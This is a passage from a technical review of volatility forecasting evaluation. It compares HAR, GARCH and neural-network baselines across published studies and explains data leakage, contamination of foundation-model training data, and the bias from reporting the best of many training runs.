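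The k/n rule predicts the effect of window length, but the effect of refitting is hard to explain. A 630-day window replaces only one of its days between two daily fits, so coefficients that are a few days old should be nearly the same as fresh ones. Windows of two and a half to four years did best, and they would have done badly if the true relationship changed so fast that a delay of a few days mattered. Perhaps something else changed with the refitting interval. For example, forecasts made between refits would get worse if they used inputs from the last refit date, because they would then be forecasts several days ahead. The result is quick to check, since Audrino and Chassot refitted HAR 460 times for one share in only 1.8 seconds.

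Audrino and Chassot list the fitting schemes that earlier studies used for HAR. These studies include Audrino and Knaus (2016); Liu, Pantelous and von Mettenheim (2018); Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari (2020); Qiu (2021); and Zhang and colleagues (2023). The table also gives Audrino and Chassot's summary of what each study found.

| Study | HAR fitting window, days | Days between refits | Assets | Result |
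|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audrino and Knaus | 200 to 2,000 | 1 | 9 | Lasso about equal to HAR |
| Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari | 502 | 1 | 19 | Lasso with economic and sentiment data can beat HAR |
| Liu and colleagues | 22 to 504 | 1 | 4 | Recurrent networks ahead with short windows, HAR with long ones |
| Qiu | 100 | 1 | 1 (Bitcoin) | Support vector regression beat HAR |
| Zhang and colleagues | 250, then growing | 250 | 100 | Networks beat HAR within the day, not for daily volatility |
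| Christensen and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 29 | Networks beat HAR |
| Audrino and Chassot | 630 | 1 | 1,445 | HAR ahead |

Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Support vector regression is an older machine learning method.

Audrino and Chassot conclude that HAR tends to be competitive in studies that refit it daily on long windows, and tends to be beaten in studies with poor fitting schemes. The pattern is loose, since Zhang and colleagues refitted HAR least often and their networks still did not beat it on daily volatility. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who varied the window within a single study and found that the best model changed with it.

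### Forecasts on the wrong scale

A GARCH forecast can follow the rises and falls in volatility but still be at the wrong level. The researcher may have annualised it, which multiplies a daily volatility by about 16, or mixed up fractions and per cent, which changes a variance by a factor of 10,000. The overnight gap, covered in the section on the target, also shifts the level. MSE and MAE then mostly measure the error in level.

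*Can LSTM outperform volatility-econometric models?* (Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin, 2022) compares LSTM networks with GARCH, HAR and an exponentially weighted moving average on six assets. One of its tables covers Bitcoin, with 252 days of validation data. The target is daily realized volatility, computed from one-minute prices and written as a fraction. In units of 0.00001, the MSE is 3,348 for GARCH(1,1) and 17.3 for the moving average. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 18.3 percentage points of daily volatility for GARCH and 1.3 points for the moving average.

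The moving average is almost a special case of GARCH, so GARCH could copy it closely if both models had the same input, the same scale and a sensible fit. The GARCH equation therefore cannot explain a gap this large. GARCH's average percentage error was 719 per cent. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 per cent, because volatility cannot be negative, so the GARCH forecasts must have been far too high, on average between six and eight times the outcome.

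The moving average and the GARCH model probably also had different inputs. The moving average performed about as well as HAR (17.3 against 17.4), which would be surprising if it had smoothed single squared daily returns, so Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin probably ran it on past realized volatility. That would give it better information than a GARCH model working from daily returns, but it would not explain why the GARCH forecasts were several times too high. The tables list the GARCH model's order, (1,1), but not its estimated parameters, so readers cannot determine the cause. One possible cause is the fitting data, which go back to the end of 2011 and include early years when Bitcoin's price moved far more.

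The next table gives the test MSE for all six assets, in the same units. The LSTM is the version for which Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin tuned the number of past values used as input.

| Asset and target | GARCH(1,1) | Moving average | HAR | Tuned LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, daily | 111.2 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Dell, daily | 79.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| CBS, daily | 14.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
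| S&P 500, monthly | 174.3 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Bitcoin, daily | 11,810 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 24.4 |
| Ethereum, hourly | 584.5 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

On Bitcoin, the LSTM has an R-squared of 0.998 relative to GARCH but only 0.06 relative to HAR, so a paper that compared it with GARCH alone would have made the network look much stronger. On Ethereum, HAR had a lower error than the LSTM, and an LSTM without the tuned input length did worse than HAR on all six assets. Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin treat HAR and the moving average as the closest rivals, so their main claim does not rest on the odd GARCH numbers.

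For the three shares, GARCH's average percentage errors were between 82 and 139 per cent. The overnight gap could account for much of that error. In Hansen and Lunde's IBM data, the variance from close to close was 4.49 times the realized variance of the trading day. A GARCH model that correctly forecast close-to-close volatility would therefore give 2.1 times the trading-day target, an error of 112 per cent. Bitcoin trades around the clock and has no such gap.

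Dividing the average forecast by the average outcome over the fitting period is enough to catch errors like these. If the ratio is far from one, the researcher should look for the cause. If the cause is only that the models forecast different quantities, dividing the baseline's later forecasts by this ratio puts them on the target's scale.

### HAR against machine learning on 1,445 shares

Audrino and Chassot then fitted HAR carefully and compared it with machine learning. They had trading data for roughly 6,000 American shares and kept the 1,445 that were present throughout 2015 to 2023. The models forecast the logarithm of the next day's realized variance, calculated from five-minute returns. Every day, they refitted the logarithmic form of HAR to the latest 630 trading days. They chose this scheme using data up to 2021 and scored the models from January 2022 to late 2023, so the test period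 did not influence the choice.

They estimated HAR by ordinary least squares (OLS) and by weighted least squares (WLS), which can give less weight to days when errors tend to be large. They fitted each version separately for each share and pooled across all shares, with and without the VIX. The four machine learning models were lasso, a random forest, gradient boosted trees and a feedforward network. A random forest averages many decision trees, gradient boosting adds small trees one by one to correct earlier trees' errors, and a feedforward network passes its inputs through layers of units without keeping a state. All four models took 100 past daily values as inputs.

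The table shows the percentage of shares for which each model was in the model confidence set, which contains the models that a test cannot distinguish from the best one. Several models can be in the set for the same share, so the columns add up to more than 100. The MSE is calculated on log variance.

| Model | MSE, no VIX | QLIKE, no VIX | MSE, with VIX | QLIKE, with VIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
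| HAR (OLS) | 61.6 | 22.1 | 88.5 | 38.6 |
| HAR (WLS) | 37.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 85.5 |
| HAR (OLS, pooled) | 59.1 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 13.4 |
| HAR (WLS, pooled) | 42.8 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 53.1 |
| Lasso | 58.3 | 20.0 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Random forest | 46.5 | 25.4 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 35.1 | 22.8 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Feedforward network | 11.1 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 36.4 |

The best HAR model beat every machine learning model on both MSE and QLIKE, but the best version was fitted by OLS for MSE and by WLS for QLIKE. A researcher who chose a weaker HAR baseline could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. HAR fitted by OLS without the VIX was in the QLIKE confidence set for only 22.1 per cent of shares, and all four machine learning models that used the VIX were in it more often. On average QLIKE, though, only lasso beat that HAR model, with 0.320 against 0.333.

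With the VIX, the network's average QLIKE was 0.571, compared with 0.313 for the best HAR model. The medians were much closer, at 0.294 and 0.239, so the network's forecasts must have been very bad on some shares. Audrino and Chassot also calculated the gains of an investor who uses the forecasts to keep a portfolio's volatility steady. Without the VIX and after trading costs, an investor using the lasso forecasts would pay 0.087 per cent of wealth to switch to HAR fitted by WLS.

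The design of this comparison favours HAR. Audrino and Chassot trained the machine learning models once, on 2016 to 2020, and used 2021 only to choose their settings. The newest training data were therefore a year old when the test began and nearly three years old when it ended, while HAR's were always one day old. This may have affected the results. Early in the test, the machine learning models with the VIX had lower errors than those without it, but later they had higher errors, as one would expect if the relationship learned by 2020 had gone out of date. HAR with the VIX kept its advantage throughout. However, the decline did not appear among the shares in the Dow Jones and Nasdaq-100 indices, where HAR still did better.

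Audrino and Chassot did not refit the machine learning models because it would have taken too much computing time. Choosing the settings and training the network took about 25 seconds per share, and doing this on each of the 460 test days for every share would take one computer about six months. But monthly refits would need only about 22 rounds, or nine days of computing, and several machines could share the work. With even less computing, they could have fit HAR once on the same five years as the networks and reported that score next to the score of the HAR refitted daily. Their stated aim was only to show that standard machine learning models do not effortlessly beat a well-fitted HAR, and their results support that.

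### Gains from many predictors and long horizons

Christensen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about machine learning. They forecast the realized variance of 29 of the 30 Dow Jones shares, using data from 2001 to 2017. In the main test, they fitted the models and chose their settings on 3,388 days of data, then tested them on the last 847 days. Each model's inputs were either the three HAR averages alone or those averages plus nine other variables, including trading volume, upcoming earnings announcements, the VIX and the volatility implied by the share's own options.

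The table gives the MSE relative to a basic HAR model with three inputs, averaged over the shares. Values below 1 mean a lower error than the HAR model. The network has two layers, with four and two units, and its forecast is the average of the ten best out of 100 trained copies. For the weekly and monthly forecasts, the target is the average variance over the period.

| Model and inputs | Next day | Next week | Next month |
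|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR, 3 inputs | 0.995 | 1.091 | 1.052 |
| Random forest, 3 inputs | 1.020 | 0.959 | 1.019 |
| Network, 3 inputs | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| HAR, 12 inputs | 0.966 | 1.037 | 1.290 |
| Log-HAR, 12 inputs | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Random forest, 12 inputs | 0.901 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| Network, 12 inputs | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.786 |

In next-day forecasts, the network with 12 inputs had an error 11.5 per cent lower than basic HAR, while Log-HAR with the same inputs had an error 9.9 per cent lower. Most of the network's gain therefore came from the extra predictors and the logarithms. Its error was only 1.7 per cent lower than that of Log-HAR with the same inputs.

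At longer horizons, Log-HAR is less accurate than the learned models. For the next month, the random forest's error was 31 per cent below that of Log-HAR with the same inputs. HAR without logarithms did worse with 12 inputs than with three, because least squares fitted noise in the additional predictors. Christensen and colleagues attribute the gains to the trees and networks better approximating how volatility depends on its distant past. However, the test period contains only about 38 separate months, and the volatility of large American companies tends to rise and fall together, so the 29 shares provide far fewer than 29 independent tests.

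With only the three HAR inputs, the network's advantage was small and depended on how the data were split. The next-day test was repeated with shorter training sets, which made the test period longer. With 1,000 training days, the same network's error was 16 per cent below HAR's, but ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, did nearly as well, at 13.5 per cent below. With 2,000 training days, seven of the eight networks were worse than HAR, and the eighth was 1.7 per cent better.

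They also scored the models on next-day forecasts of value at risk. The network's loss equalled HAR's with the three inputs and was 3.5 per cent lower with all 12.

### What the disagreement turns on

Refitting does not explain why the two studies disagree. Christensen and colleagues also refitted HAR during the test period while training their networks only once, and the networks still did well in their main test. The choice of shares does not explain it either, since HAR's lead in Audrino and Chassot's study was, if anything, larger among the Dow Jones companies.

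The networks were very different. The one in the table above has 29 weights when it takes three inputs, and Christensen and colleagues trained it on about twelve years of data. Audrino and Chassot's networks took 100 inputs and had between 205 and over 10,000 weights, with five years of training data. They also used one trained network per share instead of averaging ten. A small network with hand-built inputs is close to a HAR model with slight curvature, and it is no surprise that it forecast better than a large one trained on so little data.

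The error metrics also differ. Christensen and colleagues measured squared error on the variance, so a few turbulent days dominate the score, while Audrino and Chassot measured it on the logarithm of the variance, which weights days more evenly.

The studies overlap on next-day forecasts from past volatility, where HAR and a well-built alternative differ by a few per cent and the better model depends on the study design. The large gains appear with many predictors and horizons of a week or more, which Audrino and Chassot did not test. The best evidence for these gains comes from the random forest, because Christensen and colleagues moved it forward through the test period in the same way as HAR. With three inputs, it was no more accurate than HAR for the next day or month, but with 12 it was much more accurate at the longer horizons. It has not yet been compared with a HAR model fitted by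 WLS at those horizons, or with one that uses carefully selected predictors.

Two recent studies keep both the foundation models and their baselines up to date. Rahimikia and colleagues updated their fine-tuned foundation models on the same yearly schedule as the CatBoost baseline. In Brini's study, the foundation models' weights stay fixed, but their forecasts use data as recent as the data used to refit HAR each day.

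### A minimum set of baselines

The baselines a paper needs depend on the data its network uses. Each row of the table lists a simple model and an explanation for the network's success that comparing the two can rule out.

| Baseline | Needed when | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance over the fitting period | Always | The network has learned only the average level |
| Persistence | The target is realized variance or volatility | The network mostly repeats the last value |
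| Exponentially weighted average, λ = 0.94 | The network uses daily returns | Simple smoothing is enough |
| GARCH(1,1), at least 500 days and preferably 1,000 or more | The network uses daily returns | A fitted three-parameter model is enough |
| GJR-GARCH | The assets are shares | The gain is only the leverage effect |
| HAR and Log-HAR, fitted to about two and a half to four years | The network uses intraday data | The gain comes from the intraday data |
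| Log-HAR or a penalised regression with all the network's inputs | The network has extra predictors | The gain comes from the predictors |

For a horizon of a week or a month, the researcher should fit HAR directly to the average variance over that period. For series with a regular cycle, such as hourly electricity demand, the persistence baseline should repeat the value from one cycle earlier, because a forecast that repeats the last value is too easy to beat.

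A paper should also report each baseline's fitting window, refitting interval, estimation method and estimated parameters, and the ratio of its average forecast to the average outcome. If the network takes too much compute to refit as often as the baseline, the paper can report two scores for the baseline, one with daily refitting and one with refitting on the network's schedule. The difference shows how much fresher data affects the result.

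## Splitting the data by time and keeping the future out

An out-of-sample score estimates future accuracy only if every number behind a forecast existed on the day of the forecast. Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches the model or influences choices about it. It is usually accidental. For example, a researcher may smooth a series before splitting it, or use a foundation model whose training data included the test data.

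### The procedure

A researcher with 3,000 trading days might use the first 1,500 for training, the next 500 for validation and the last 1,000 for testing, with the same cut-off dates for every asset. The researcher fits the model's parameters on the training period and uses the validation period to make all other choices, such as the length of the fitting window, the number of layers in a network and when to stop training. The model should be scored on the test period only once. If the researcher changes a setting after seeing the score and tests again, the test period has become a second validation period.

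On a single series, a fixed origin gives only one forecast for each step ahead, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that its error may reflect whatever was happening at that moment. A rolling origin gives a new forecast every day. The fitting window can grow with each new day, which suits short series, or stay the same length by dropping the oldest day, which helps when old data have become misleading.

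A model can forecast from a new origin without being refitted. A GARCH model, for example, can keep the same ω, α and β for a month while its variance forecast changes with each day's return. Researchers should refit every model on the same schedule, since outdated parameters put a model at a disadvantage, as the comparisons with HAR showed.

In the pseudocode, example s has inputs up to day s and a target that is complete on day s + h.

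```
split the dates, in order, into TRAINING, VALIDATION and TEST
h = horizon in days;  W = window length;  R = days between refits

walk_forward(model, settings, period):
    for each day t whose target day t + h lies in period:
        if there is no fit yet, or the last fit is R days old:
            rows = the latest W examples s with s + h <= t
            fit the scaling constants on rows
            fit the model on rows
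        forecast the target for day t + h from data up to day t
    return the average loss

for each model, baselines included:
    best[model] = settings with the lowest walk_forward(model, settings, VALIDATION)

for each model, baselines included:
    score[model] = walk_forward(model, best[model], TEST)
```

With a growing window, the researcher keeps all past rows instead of only the latest W. A network that stops training when its validation error rises needs fresh validation data at each refit. That data should come from the end of the current window, never from the days the network is about to forecast.

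### Leaks in preparing the data

Networks train better when their inputs have a similar scale, so researchers often subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, or rescale the series to run from 0 to 1. The leak occurs when they calculate these constants from the whole series. Suppose realized variance never exceeded 15 in the training period but reached 60 in a crash during the test period. If the 0-to-1 scale is based on the full sample, the largest training value becomes 0.25, and a network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 can forecast the crash. If the scale is based on the training period alone, the crash becomes 4, and the same network can never forecast more than 15. Calculating the constants from the fitting window, as in the pseudocode, prevents the leak. The leak makes no difference for an ordinary linear regression, because the coefficients adjust to any choice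 of constants.

Smoothing is far more dangerous. Suppose a series x is pure noise, and a researcher adds a three-day average centred on each day as an input:

c = (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ + xₜ₊₁) / 3

A linear regression on xₜ, xₜ₋₁ and c, the mean of xₜ₋₁, xₜ and xₜ₊₁, can forecast tomorrow's value without error, since xₜ₊₁ = 3c − xₜ − xₜ₋₁. The R-squared is 1 even though nobody can forecast the series, and keeping the data in time order does not prevent this.

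Many hybrid models also leak future data, though less visibly. They split the series into slow and fast components with a wavelet transform or a related method, then forecast each component with a network. When the split is computed over the whole series, a component's value on one day depends on later days. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (Nikseresht, 2025) proves this for the empirical wavelet transform. Rerunning the decomposition at each forecast date, using only the data up to that date, prevents the leak. *VMDNet* (2025), a model for electricity demand, achieves the same effect by decomposing each input window separately. This takes more computing, and the components are usually least accurate at the end of a window, where they matter most for the forecast.

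Timing errors can also leak future data into a forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole day, so it can't be run before midnight. Forecasting today's realized variance from today's closing VIX is the same mistake.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured the effects of several of these leaks by introducing them one at a time. They used daily prices of 439 American and 186 Chinese shares and tested six kinds of model on each year from 2016 to 2024, always in time order. Each model ranked the shares after the close, and a portfolio bought the top tenth at the next morning's opening price. The table shows the Sharpe ratio for American shares with forecasts five days ahead, after trading costs of 0.05 per cent, and how much each leak changed it. In the column for same-day trades, the portfolio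 bought at the morning price using that day's high, low, close and volume.

| Model | No leak | Centred averages | Same-day trades | Full-sample scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 |
| Graph network | 0.33 | +18.83 | +21.06 | +0.04 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 |
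| Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 |

A Sharpe ratio of 20 is so implausibly high that a researcher who got one would look for the mistake, but weaker versions of the same leak could produce believable numbers. The leak could not affect the momentum rule, which ranks shares by their past 20-day return and uses no centred averages. Full-sample scaling made little difference except for the transformer, a type of network that weighs all its inputs against one another.

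*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a similar ranking on 2,047 datasets, most of them not time series. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Preprocessing on the full data raised AUC by less than 0.005. Among 129 datasets with dates, training on future data raised AUC by an average of 0.023 where the data changed over time and by almost nothing in the rest.

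### Leaks across the split

Machine learning researchers often shuffle their examples before dividing them into training and test sets. With time series, a shuffled test day has training days on both sides of it, so the task changes from forecasting to filling a gap. Suppose a series depends only on its previous value and has a one-day autocorrelation of 0.6. The best forecast from past values has an R-squared of 0.36, as in the section on R-squared. An estimate that also used the following day's value could reach 0.53.

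Hewamalage and colleagues cite proof that random cross-validation, which shuffles the data, works for a pure autoregression if its errors are uncorrelated over time. A pure autoregression, such as HAR, is a model whose inputs are a fixed number of past values. Random cross-validation doesn't suit GARCH and LSTM models, because they process the series in order. A safer version discards a block of days on each side of every test day.

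Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested a related mistake, cutting the series into overlapping input windows before dividing it into training and test sets. They trained a small LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures and compared the result with windows cut after the division. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data takes a turn as the test set, the leak lowered the root mean squared error for forecasts three steps ahead by 20.5 per cent, from 2.89 to 2.30. With a single split in time order, the difference was usually under 5 per cent, which is plausible because only the last few training windows then reach past the split, by a few days at most. But even their clean version of ten-fold cross-validation trains on later data for nine of the ten test blocks, so the experiment measures only part of the leak. It also covers only one series.

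When targets span several days, there must be a gap between the training examples and the first test forecast. Suppose the target is the average variance over the next 22 days and the first test forecast is made after the close on day T. A training example from day T − 1 has a target covering days T to T + 21, which shares 21 of its 22 days with the first test target. The researcher has to drop the last 21 examples before T because their targets all include days after T. The condition s + h ≤ t in the pseudocode excludes them, and Brini followed the same rule for regressions fitted directly at each horizon. Leaving out the gap does limited damage if the model is fitted once, since only the first month of test forecasts overlaps with the training targets, but with daily refitting the leak recurs on every day of the test.

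Information can leak between correlated assets even when each series is split cleanly by time. Suppose a researcher tunes a network on one bank's shares from 2020 to 2021 and tests it on another bank's shares over the same dates. The settings that did best for the first bank in the March 2020 crash will probably do well for the second, so the test no longer shows how someone would have done without knowing a crash was coming. To prevent this, the tuning and training data for every asset must end before the first test date of any asset.

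Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, measured this effect for training data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and had it forecast the S&P 500, which was not in the training data. The clean model's index data ended in December 2019, and the leaky model's ran to December 2020, which added about 1,600 observations among 205,000. Up to 1 May 2020, the average MAE was about 217 index points for the clean model and 190 for the leaky one, a reduction of 12 per cent. For the rest of the year the two were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The leaky model did better in eight of ten training runs, but all ten forecast the same crash, which Meyer and colleagues chose because it hit every market at once. They also describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on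 public transport in Madrid, in which training on bus, road and train traffic from the test period cut the MAE for metro traffic by 43 per cent.

### Revised data and missing companies

Statistical offices revise figures such as economic growth for years after publication, so a backtest on the latest figures uses numbers nobody had at the time. Researchers who add economic variables to a volatility model need the version that was available on each forecast date, with its publication date. Revisions are much less of a problem for prices and realized variance.

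The choice of companies can also let future information into a test. Audrino and Chassot kept only shares that were present throughout 2015 to 2023, and Brini kept forty with complete data from 2015 to 2026. Nobody in 2015 could have known which companies would survive. These samples leave out firms that went bankrupt, whose volatility often rose suddenly before they failed. It isn't clear which models this favours, because all of them are tested on the same sample, but the scores probably make volatility look easier to forecast than it was. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing companies from a list dated before the test begins and keeping each one until its shares stop trading.

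### How long the test is and what happens in it

A test can be free of leaks and still mislead if it covers an unusual period. Suppose HAR has an MSE of 1 on calm days and 100 on crisis days, while a network has 0.9 and 150. Over 1,000 calm days, the network's MSE is 10 per cent lower. If 20 of the 1,000 days are crisis days instead, HAR's MSE is 2.98 and the network's is 3.88, which is 30 per cent higher. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether the data end before or after the crisis.

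Whether the training period contains a crisis also matters. A random forest forecasts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a variance above the highest one in that data. Hewamalage and colleagues show the same weakness in other machine learning models on a series that drifts above its training range. GARCH and HAR raise their forecasts in proportion to recent movements, even when those movements are larger than any in the training data. If the only crisis falls in the validation period, the researcher will choose settings that suit a crisis.

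A test set can have many days but little variety. In the GARCH example, the effect of a shock halves in about 34 days, so a test year of 252 days may hold only a few separate bursts of volatility. A better test covers several years, with both calm and turbulent periods, and the paper reports the score for each year as well as the total. With a rolling origin, a long test period takes less data away from training, because early test days become training data for later forecasts.

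### What a pretrained model has already seen

Researchers using a foundation model control its inputs but not its training data. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish feature leakage, where the inputs contain future information, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcomes during pretraining. A careful split prevents feature leakage, but it cannot remove what the model has already learned.

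Overlap between training and test data is common. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6 per cent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The same data often circulate under several names. One set of electricity records, for example, appears as Electricity, ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to detect overlap by briefly training a model on a dataset and measuring how fast the model's error falls and how far its weights move.

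It is less clear how much the overlap improves scores. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, used daily records from American rain gauges, some of which are in Chronos's training files. They matched 299 windows with those files value by value and compared them with 300 windows from the same years, taken from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had been trained on. After an adjustment for how hard each window was to forecast, any advantage from training on a gauge was at most 5 to 6 per cent of the model's training loss.

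They also planted copies of series in the training data and continued training. The other models forecast the copies noticeably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, and Salesforce's Moirai showed no noticeable improvement even after 320. They estimate that Chronos saw each day of a rain record about once in its original training.

The result covers one variable and one family of models. Both groups of gauges also recorded the same storms, so the comparison cannot show whether models gain an advantage from seeing the weather through neighbouring gauges. A 5 per cent difference would matter for volatility, where Brini's best foundation model had a loss 1.6 per cent below Log-HAR's, although on a different measure.

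Brini gives reasons to doubt that overlap explains that lead. The winner was the smallest of the nine models, so it had the least capacity to memorise, and no developer reported realized volatility in the training data. Where the developers' papers allow a count, financial and economic series make up at most about 1 per cent of the training observations. But several developers have not published what is in their data, and a model can learn about the 2020 crash from other series.

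Training a model on future data can even make its forecasts worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used the financial foundation models that Rahimikia and colleagues had trained separately for each year. They forecast the return on the American market with a model whose training data ended before the forecast year, and again with models whose training data ended up to three years later. The later models had larger squared errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Among models trained on companies worldwide, the later versions were slightly better at the median. Each year's model was trained from scratch, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs rather than from the extra data. The later models' forecasts are still not a fair test, because an investor could not have had those models at the time.

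Meyer and colleagues propose starting the test the day after the newest observation used by any model in the comparison, regardless of what the training data contain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied a version of this rule in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. They compared 13 forecasters on data from 1 January 2026 onwards, after the release of all six pretrained models in the test. Pretrained models came first in five of seven groups of series, and Theta, a classical method, came first on electricity. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from repeating the value from a week earlier.

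The largest gain, an MASE 28 per cent below that of the best classical method, was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages. TimesFM performed best on these series, and its developers say most of its training data was earlier Wikipedia visits. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test period rules out memorising the test days but not familiarity with the type of series. That familiarity helps in forecasting Wikipedia visits, but we can infer little from it about how well the model would forecast volatility.

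Recent data also differ from old data for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang and colleagues found rainfall after June 2024 easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, by about twice the gap they were trying to measure. A model's scores before and after its release date therefore cannot be compared directly. A later section discusses a similar check on volatility.

### Reported overlap, withheld data and live forecasts

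*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks built from public data. It relies on the developers of pretrained models to state, for each task, whether any part of the dataset, at the same frequency, was in the training data. If it was, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean scoring models on different sets of tasks, and dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new entry.

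Developers reported that training data overlapped with 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10 for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2, which ranked first. When Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

The rule depends on honest and complete reports, and the people who run the benchmark also develop the Chronos models. The rule doesn't cover training on correlated series from the test period. Nor does it cover training on the same data at another frequency, such as hourly instead of daily, which Meyer and colleagues count as leakage. Substituting Chronos-Bolt's scores on the affected tasks removes the advantage of a model that would have beaten it there, but helps a weaker model that reports an overlap.

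Competitions such as those on the website Kaggle withhold the test data instead. This prevents direct training on the outcomes, but the organisers have to limit submissions, or entrants could use repeated scores to work out the outcomes. Entrants also can't see which series their model got wrong. If the withheld data come from the past, a pretrained model may still have been trained on correlated series from the same dates.

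The strictest method is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (2026) does this for activity on GitHub, and *TS-Arena* (2025) has done it for a year on energy data. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of Nordic electricity, distinguishes this kind of test from one that only uses recent data. Its recent-data test covers hours after the models' release, but the researchers made the forecasts once the outcomes were known. In its live test, a scheduled program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after the last data point, when most of the target hours are still in the future.

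Live forecasts rule out both direct and indirect leakage, but not familiarity with the type of series. They are also slow to collect. Brini's test had 1,786 daily forecasts for each share, which would take seven years to collect live. Adding more shares helps only a little because their volatility moves together, and the test period may not include a crisis.

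## Choosing datasets, settings and runs after seeing the scores

Even when no forecast uses future data, a researcher can look at the test scores many times. Someone who trains a network 30 times, or tests it on ten datasets, can report only the best result. The published error is then lower than the one a reader would get by repeating the work. In a 2026 study of the S&P 500, one network does worse than the persistence forecast on average, but the best of its 30 runs would probably beat it.

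### The best of many noisy scores

A network starts training from random weights, so two runs with identical data and settings end with different errors. Suppose each run's error is

error = μ + σz

where μ is the average over all possible runs, σ is their standard deviation and z is a standard normal draw. The average of N independent runs is an unbiased estimate of μ. The lowest of N runs is, on average,

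μ − cσ

where c depends only on N:

| Runs, N | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The best of 30 runs scores about two standard deviations better than a typical run. The same applies to the best of 30 equally good settings. If the settings produce similar forecasts, their scores are correlated, so the best one gains less from luck, as if there were fewer than 30 settings.

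The run with the best test score may really be better than the others, because some starting weights may lead to a better network. But its score also reflects luck, which does not carry over to new days. A researcher who wants to use a single run can choose it on the validation data and then score it once on the test data.

N includes unreported runs and other people's runs. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes how research on long-horizon forecasting has settled on fixed datasets and horizons and on two metrics, MSE and MAE. If 100 teams test equally good methods on the same data and only the winner publishes, the published score is about 2.5 standard deviations too good, even though each team tested only once. Some statistical tests, covered in the next section, correct for the number of models compared, but they need an accurate count.

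### Thirty runs per network on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025, and the test covers the last 966 trading days. The inputs are the latest close, the VIX, four economic series and three technical indicators. They compared persistence with five linear regressions, 12 LSTM designs and 12 plain recurrent network designs. They chose each network design's training settings on validation data, then trained it 30 times, for a total of 720 networks.

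The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), in index points, for the design they picked from each family. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Model | Average RMSE | Standard deviation | Expected best of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | | |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | | |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 | 52.92 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 | 53.39 |
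| Recurrent network, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 | 54.57 |
| Recurrent network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 | 53.34 |

None of the 24 designs and none of the linear regressions had a lower average error than persistence. But the best of the 30 one-layer LSTM runs should have an error near 54.06 − 2.04 × 0.56 = 52.9, which is below persistence's 53.16. The chance that at least one of the 30 runs beats persistence is about 81 per cent. If one does, a paper that reported only that run would conclude that the LSTM is better than persistence.

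Reporting the best run also favours models whose results vary more between runs. The three-layer network has the lowest average error, but the one-layer LSTM has the lowest expected error on its best run because its results vary more.

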